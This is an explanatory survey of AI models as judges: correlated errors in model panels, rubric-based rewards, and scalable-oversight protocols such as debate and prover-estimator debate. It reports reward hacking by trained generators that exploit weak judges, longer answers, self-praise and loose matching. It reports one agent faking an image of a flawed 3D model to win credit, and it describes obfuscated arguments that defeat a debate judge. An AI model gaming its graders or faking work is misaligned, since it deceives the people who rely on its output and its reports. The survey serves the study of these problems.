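A majority vote among several judges can be more accurate than a single judge if their errors are independent. For example, if three judges each give a yes-or-no verdict and are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the chance that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Suppose all three models are wrong on the same 15% of questions. To be right on 80% of all questions, each must be right on 94.1% of the rest (0.80 / 0.85). If their errors on the rest are independent, the majority answer is right on 99.0% of them, or 84.2% of all questions.

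| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| All three agree | 52% | 86% |
| A unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.5% | 17.5% |

The worse panel agrees more often, so someone building a panel without labels would probably prefer it. Adding enough judges would bring accuracy close to 100% if their errors were independent, but the blind spot limits it to 85% no matter how many are added.

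A formula from survey statistics shows how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the blind-spot example, φ is about 0.71, so the three judges are worth 1.2 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct label. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and the roughly 94% that independent judges would have reached. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

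Many of these items were ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't always wrong. But even on the items that people found easy, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Using models from different companies barely helped, since errors correlated at 0.389 between model families and about 0.44 within them. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

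*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in larger surveys, comparing 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time in the larger one (13% expected by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The mistakes that better models still make are therefore harder to catch by comparing models.

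In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A builder would need labelled questions to identify the best model before switching to it.

It may be possible to choose less similar judges. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models' ordinary writing was by compressing their answers together, after correcting for character frequency. The least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. This method needs no labels, but they did not test whether a panel chosen this way is more accurate.

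### Prompts that agreement can help with

Agreement is most useful for prompts with short answers that a program can compare, in subjects where models are usually right. Arithmetic and well-documented facts qualify. For a history of the Suez Canal, the system can ask several models about each date, but it can't take a useful vote on the whole text because no two histories will be identical.

Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement, because if two models give different years for the canal's opening, at least one of them is wrong. The system can then spend money on a search for that question. In Kohli's test the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others, so checking disputed answers first makes sense. The system should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because they will include any errors that all the models share.

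Agreement between models about the wedding toast would show what models tend to rate as funny, but the family may not find the same things funny. Agreement about whether the First World War would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived might show only that the models were trained on the same historians' work.

Agreement between models is no evidence that an answer is right when they have all learned the same mistake. Suppose a popular book gives the wrong date for one of the curator's artefacts, and many websites have copied the date. Models that learned from those pages will confidently repeat it in sample after sample. The curator could catch the error by checking the museum's own catalogue, but not by asking another model that had learned from the same pages.

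## Giving a model judge written criteria

A judge asked only whether an answer is good has to rely on the idea of good it learned in training, which other models may share. A builder can instead give it written criteria, so that it has to check for particular things and people can read what those are. The criteria can cover every prompt, one kind of task or a single prompt.

### From general principles to questions about the answer

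Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the general version, in which researchers wrote one short list of principles for every prompt. A model judge received two answers and one of the principles, and chose the answer that fitted it better. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, but people still supplied the preferences for helpfulness. Because the principles were the same for every prompt, the judge could use them to pick the less harmful answer but not to determine which facts an account of an obscure artefact should contain. The researchers also found that models trained for too long began adding stock reassurances to their answers to hostile prompts.

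Moonshot AI's technical report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes a similar judge in a commercial laboratory. On prompts without an automatic check, the model compares its own answers in pairs, using core values for the assistant, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request. One rule forbids opening with praise for the user, and another forbids explaining why the answer is good. These rules are sensible, but they cover only tricks that someone has already noticed. Moonshot also keeps retraining the judge on prompts that do have automatic checks. It warns that the criteria can favour confident answers to ambiguous questions.

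A standard for one kind of task can be as short as a question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask the judge something like "Is the answer correct?" and turn the probability it gives to "Yes" into a reward. With several judges and questions, the reward is

r = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

Here pⱼₖ is the probability that judge j assigns to the desired reply to question k, and the builder chooses the weights v and w. With one judge, one question and weights of 1, a 90% probability of "Yes" gives −0.11, a 50% probability gives −0.69 and a 10% probability gives −2.30.

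When a small model trained on school arithmetic by judging its own answers against written criteria, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of the same model trained with an answer key. Much longer training made its accuracy collapse, but showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented this.

The wording of the question put to the judge mattered a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers supplied the correct answer with each training problem, then a random answer with each test problem. Models rewarded for correctness, whether by the answer key or by the judge, often wrote solutions that supported the random answer. For another model, the researchers asked the judge whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. That model did not follow the random answers and got over 80% of the problems right.

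Adding a question can also lower accuracy on some tests. When Rentschler and Roberts added a question about whether the supplied text supported the answer, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test of keeping to a text that contradicts common knowledge. But average accuracy on the reading tests used for training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and accuracy on one of them, DROP, halved.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

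A rubric goes further and sets criteria for a single prompt, each with a weight. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, give the reward as

R = (Σ w over desirable features judged present + Σ |w| over faults judged absent) / Σ |w| over all criteria

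For example, the judge might miss that one of the curator's lists explains the mystery of only four of its five artefacts.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's points | Correct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has five artefacts, each from a different culture and period | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains what is puzzling about every artefact | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps every account under 60 words | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Includes a famous object | −4 | 4 | 4 |
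| Reward | | 12/14 = 0.86 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The list gets four points for leaving out famous objects, so a blank page would score 4/14, or 0.29.

A mistake of this kind may do no harm in training. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so if the judge gives all four lists the same three undeserved points, every reward rises by 0.21 and the update doesn't change. A mistake does harm when it favours some answers over others, because training then makes those answers more common.

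### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

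Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise, each is 0. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3. The rate is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30%. If even one panel model accepts that criterion, the rate is zero, so the measure is more likely to be too low than too high.

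With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of the rise is to be expected, because once real improvement runs out, most new credits will be mistakes even if the generator hasn't learned new ways to fool the judge. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence of harm. The model trained with the weak judge improved on it from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

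The panel is also not clearly better than the strong judge. In a separate test that compared model grades with those of medical and science experts, the panel models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between graders of similar quality.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups of roughly equal size:

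- Partial credit for compound criteria (36%). The criterion asks for two things and the answer has one, like the missing mystery in the curator's list.
- Reading between the lines (35%). The answer never makes the required point, but the judge infers it from context.
- Loose matching (29%). The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the precise claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Splitting a criterion of the form "A and B" into two could prevent some of the mistakes in the first group, although the study did not test this.

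### Knowing when to stop

The weak judge's own scores gave no warning, because they kept rising until about the end of training. Paying three frontier models to grade every checkpoint would give one, but at a price. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the generator:

1. Show the generator the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
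2. Compute the average log-probability per token that it gives those answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Compute the same thing for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the second step's result from the third's, and average over all the answers.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the generator writes more as it would if it could see the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped moving toward zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs.

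Stopping training on time would mainly have saved computing, since the panel's medical score peaked near 0.38 and had fallen only to 0.36 by step 450. In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the medical rubric while answering, about twice the best score that training achieved without it. One likely reason is that many criteria contain the facts the answer needs, such as how blood plasma volume changes in pregnancy. A high rubric score may therefore show that the model received the answers along with the question.

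### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

A stronger judge fixes only mistakes in applying the rubric. To find out whether the rubrics themselves rewarded the right things, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

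| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and under 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. A longer answer has more chances to include the things it should contain, and average length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. As answers met more of the criteria for what to include, they also made more false claims, but mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many of these criteria an answer met.

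The original answers may not have been better. The instructions for grading without a rubric asked for a conciseness score and told the models to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Those instructions also set a standard, one that favors the opposite kind of answer from the rubric. No doctors compared the answers. Still, all three panel models reported a fall in factual correctness, which is bad by any reasonable standard for medical advice.

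A rubric can include more faults, but listing every way an answer could be bad is much harder than listing what a good answer contains. Adding a fault also helps only if the judge can detect it.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Judges also have preferences that aren't in any rubric, and the best known is for longer answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubrics from several methods and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with a reference model's. With rubrics from one existing method, the model's win rate rose from 27.7% to 40.0%. After a statistical correction for length, it rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%, so most of the improvement was associated with longer answers.

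Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to an ordinary judge. They added a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise for itself. They tested each feature on two sets of prompts, and the generator learned to earn the bonus in six of the eight runs.

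How soon the generator began exploiting a feature depended on how often that feature accompanied good answers at the start. On instruction-following prompts, the chosen words were slightly more common in good answers, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the generator didn't begin exploiting it until around step 478. Generators should therefore start exploiting a bias towards length early, because thorough answers tend to be long.

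Self-praise started late but did the most damage. The model trained with that bonus scored 23.7 on instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 31.7 before any training. On Arena-Hard, a general test scored by a model judge, it did slightly better than the model trained without a bonus, so a builder who used only that test would have missed the problem.

A judge may also favour its own work, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). This is a problem for any system in which one model both writes and grades. If the curator put her own list among the generator's lists, the judge might rank hers last because it was unfamiliar.

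An average rubric score can hide poor work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models scored 65% on average for work such as graphic design and research planning. A research plan that meets two thirds of its criteria can still be unusable to a client.

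A model judge can rank AI agents correctly and still give them badly wrong absolute scores. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, a model judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the human evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times, but still ranked the models correctly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software, and better criteria would not have taught it how to do that.

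### Making a rubric harder to exploit

A rubric that never changes gives the generator a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The judge grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. If the random draw removes the second criterion from the curator's rubric, the list scores 9/11 whether or not the judge would have made its mistake. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the score only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well under most draws.

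To test whether dropout helped, the researchers had two judges grade answers to prompts outside the training set every 20 training steps. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much and was not used in training. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table compares that model with one trained at 50% dropout.

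| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only the training judge credits | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. In both subjects, the best checkpoint of the ordinary run scored higher than the late average with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a builder who has no good way to tell when to stop training. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

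The seven-point gain in science is fairly convincing, but the medical gains are less so. Nearly every result comes from a single run. The one repeated result was for a 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, which scored 26.2% and then 23.1% with 50% dropout, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, that requirement disappears entirely only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit. This raised the late average by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. The largest gain was again in the repeated medical case, where the first pair of runs showed the opposite result.

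*Rubric Armor* repairs the rubric before training starts. In each round, one model writes an answer designed to get full marks despite a serious defect, and describes the defect. If the answer does get full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row bring no change.

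In one of the paper's examples, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the answer got full marks.

Across nine test sets, the judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% with the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that had them. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures, but GPT-4.1 did the scoring, so the usual doubts about model judges apply.

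This approach suits the curator's problem better than dropout, which can remove criteria but can't add a missing one. An attacker could submit five invented artefacts and admit they were invented, which would make the defect easy to confirm. The repaired rubric might then require every artefact to appear in a museum catalogue. During training, though, nobody would tell the judge which artefacts were invented, so it would need access to the catalogue.

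### Testing rubrics on questions with no answer

A builder can also test a rubric-writing model on prompts that demand more than the evidence supports. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 such prompts, each with a small set of documents and a certificate listing the claims they permit. The model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate. An attacker then writes an answer intended to score as highly as possible. The rubric fails if this answer breaks the certificate's rules and still scores at least as well as an honest one.

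One prompt asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents do not allow an estimate, scored 36.

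Across 150 of these prompts, the attacker beat between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed least often, but it was also the attacker and the model that checked for violations. On 45 prompts chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the failure rates were between 36% and 98%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models that received it, but two of the three changes could easily be due to chance, and at least 22% of the rubrics still failed.

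Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on those 45 prompts, but the same certificates were also used to define failure, which makes the result less impressive. It still suggests that the models had more trouble working out what the evidence allowed than turning that into criteria.

The failure rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, and changed only the model that looked for violations. The share of rubrics found to have failed was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. All three models were given the certificate, which is a more precise written standard than most judges get.

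## Choosing a protocol when the judge is weaker than the models it checks

Written criteria help only a judge that can tell whether an answer meets them. "Has no security holes" is a clear criterion for a million-line program, but a judge that can't follow the program can't apply it. One response is to let strong models do most of the checking and leave the judge a few small questions it can answer. The rules for doing this, called a protocol, specify which model makes which claims, what the judge checks and how the judge decides.

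Researchers have proved guarantees for several protocols, but each guarantee holds only under certain conditions. A builder choosing a protocol should give those conditions at least as much weight as the guarantee.

### Splitting the task into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, passes these to copies of a model and combines the replies. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. They repeat the process with the improved model, which can handle harder subquestions. In a system without people, a model would also have to do the splitting and combining.

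Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, splits up the evaluation instead. Developers first train helper models on easier tasks, then use them to judge a harder one. For a history of the Suez Canal, one helper might check dates and another might look for omissions. The evaluator reads the helpers' reports and scores the history, and developers use the scores to train the generator.

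Both methods need parts that a judge can assess separately. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one clause of a lease would also miss a loophole that two clauses create together.

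*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debate also ends in small, checkable pieces. In debate, however, a second model earns its reward by finding the piece that is wrong.

### How a debate narrows a long argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of debate. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which model gave the most useful true information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

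Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming:

1. The generator submits a large change to a program.
2. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The generator traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
4. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code).
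5. The generator cites the library's documentation.
6. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up a version number. If the critic is right, the program has an error. If the critic is wrong, the failed objection is good evidence for the program only if the critic would have raised a better one had it existed.

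Irving and colleagues make the same point by describing the full reason for an answer as a tree of every argument and counterargument, which is too large for the judge to read. A debate follows a single branch. If both models choose their best statement each time, the end of that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as a beginner can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins. The method depends on the paper's central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

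### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The example of counting prime numbers shows how far the narrowing can go. Suppose the generator claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has time to test one number but not all hundred, so the generator has to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and the critic picks a wrong one. The generator and critic then split that half in the same way.

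| Disputed range | Generator's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, the generator's only remaining claim is that 99 is prime, and the judge can check that 99 = 9 × 11. A range of a trillion numbers would take only 40 splits.

The same trick works for any long computation that uses little memory. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose such a computation takes 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The generator gives the contents of the memory at the halfway point, the critic picks the half that contains the error, and they repeat the process on that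 half. After 100 rounds, a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

Without help, the judge could handle only problems it can solve itself. If one model proposes answers, the judge could also handle problems whose answers it can check. Each further round of objections extends this range, and a moderate number of rounds is enough to cover all of PSPACE.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power that play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. In the prime example, the assumption gives the critic the right count for each half, which it needs because knowing only that 26 was wrong wouldn't tell it which half to dispute.

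### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this weakness in debates about physics questions between human debaters with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built as a challenge for code-breakers. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably knowing which one at every split would amount to factoring the number.

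Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the case for a false answer rests on many plausible assumptions, some of them false, and neither side knows which. Barnes and Christiano could apparently build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

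A dishonest critic can also attack a sound argument by saying that anything so long must have an error somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one side that trusts it and another that suspects an error it can't locate. Spot checks rarely settle the matter, because checking 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument finds a single wrong step only 2% of the time.

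Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

### Writing the whole argument out

In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the generator writes out every step of its argument in a form that people could check. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can go through all the steps with about as much computing as it takes to carry them out, so the honest side has a winning strategy even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

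The protocol also allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan is to collect studies, drop those with clear flaws and analyse the rest. The generator drops one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this estimate, raters look at the study. The generator wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

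The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as the result isn't too sensitive to them. A number K measures this sensitivity. If the probability of a yes shifts by at most δ for every judgement, the probability of the final result must shift by less than Kδ. The number of judgements grows with K² and can be large even when K is small. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples for the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgements grows, but it isn't a guide to how many to plan for in practice.

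After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without people and trust the generator's output unless the critic objects. A system without human checks would work this way, and its evidence for each answer would be that the critic found nothing to object to.

The main drawback is having to write the argument. For the program in the earlier example, the generator would have to explain every piece of code so fully that the explanation already answered any plausible criticism. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that people can judge may be too long for a model to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano note that an expert can be right to feel 90% confident without being able to write an argument whose every step a layperson could verify.

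### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper with the programming example, doesn't require the full argument. It also relieves the critic of having to find the flaw:

1. The generator splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic, which the paper calls the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The generator picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
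4. The two models repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for the judge.

The generator gains in proportion to the critic's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The critic gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. The generator picks one at random and challenges the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. The generator therefore can't benefit from a flaw that it can't find. In the older form of debate, where the critic had to choose which subclaim to attack, the same argument would have survived 90% of the time.

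A dishonest critic could try to give everything a low probability. If the generator knows the subclaims are true, it can say each time that the probability is too low. The stakes rise from round to round and the last round uses the judge's own verdict, so a critic that keeps understating eventually loses more than it gained.

The generator must therefore know the answers to the subclaims, and the argument must also be stable. Stability is measured by a number ρ, such that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that needs ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, since a 1% error rate in each can add up to 10%. The paper's example of a stable conclusion has a ρ of 4. The conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do.

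Instability quickly weakens the reward. With d levels of splitting below the original question, an honest generator is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For d = 3, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, so training would have to learn from a very weak signal. The bound on the critic's computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

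The protocol is cautious with unstable arguments, so a true one loses and a false one still doesn't win on average. That average is over many prompts, so it doesn't show that any single accepted answer is right. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error.

### Judgement as a black box

All these debates need at least one model that argues honestly and well enough to win. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted program can prove any result in PSPACE to a much weaker one, without an opponent. That doesn't remove the need for an honest model here, because the proof turns every step of the computation into algebra and so requires an exact definition of each step. Nobody has such a definition for judgments like whether a tenant would find a clause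 unclear.

Theorists treat such a question as a call to an oracle, which returns answers without showing how it reached them. An oracle can stand for human judgement or for a database such as the web. A result relativises if it still holds whichever oracle is used. Unlike the classic single-prover result, the debate result relativises, because the judge has to consult the oracle only about the last disputed step.

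A judge model can also serve as the oracle, so the theorems apply to systems without people. They then guarantee the result that the judge model's own answers would lead to, whether that result is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that human judgement defines what is correct in both the debate proofs and the newer single-prover proofs.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why in *How to Avoid Debate*. For example, a computation might ask the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer changes the result. A judge that checks 1,000 random answers will miss the false one 99.9% of the time, but in a debate, an honest critic would point it out.

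### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this by excluding such fragile computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A result can then be false only if more than that fraction of the answers are wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong answer.

If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, a judge that checks 300 answers at random has about a 95% chance of catching it, because the chance of missing every wrong answer is below 0.99^300, or about 5%. The judge needs the same 300 checks whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten billion. If only 0.1% of the answers had to be wrong, it would need about 3,000 checks.

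Sampling alone is not enough, for two reasons. The generator might change its record after learning which answers the judge wants to see, and the judge must also know that the claimed result follows from the recorded answers. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations deals with both:

1. The generator runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
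2. It sends the judge a hash of the record, which is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the record changed.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks random entries, checks them against the fingerprint and puts the same questions to the oracle.

The fingerprint is reliable only if the generator can't find two records that share it. The guarantee therefore covers only generators with limited computing power, and depends on the cryptography being sound. Chen and colleagues also give versions without cryptography. These hold against any generator, but the judge's work grows with the size and depth of the computation.

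Another of their protocols doesn't need a robust computation and queries the oracle only once. It depends on a cryptographic assumption and requires an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can describe. A database can be put into this form, but no known polynomial of this kind describes human taste.

All of this assumes that the oracle gives the same answer every time. A judge that makes random errors would create the opposite problem by rejecting true results. Zhang and colleagues study a checker that errs, under a rule that one failed check means rejection. If its errors are independent and it gets each check right 99% of the time, a true result has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. A builder could fix the judge model's settings so that it always gives the same verdict on the same input, but this would make its errors repeatable without removing them.

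### Rewinding the generator

A model's builder can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, which nobody can do with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the fingerprint. After each restoration, the generator has no trace of the earlier question and can't adjust its next answer to fit, so its answers are in effect fixed in advance. Barnes and Christiano had already used a form of this in debate, where a debater could question a saved copy of its opponent that had no information about which part of the argument was in dispute.

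In the new protocol, the generator keeps its record in an error-correcting code, so the judge can test the record by reading a few places. The judge rewinds the generator before each reading. It then samples oracle questions, recovers the recorded answers and compares them with the oracle's. The protocol doesn't assume that any model is truthful and uses no cryptography. Its guarantee holds even against a generator with unlimited computing power.

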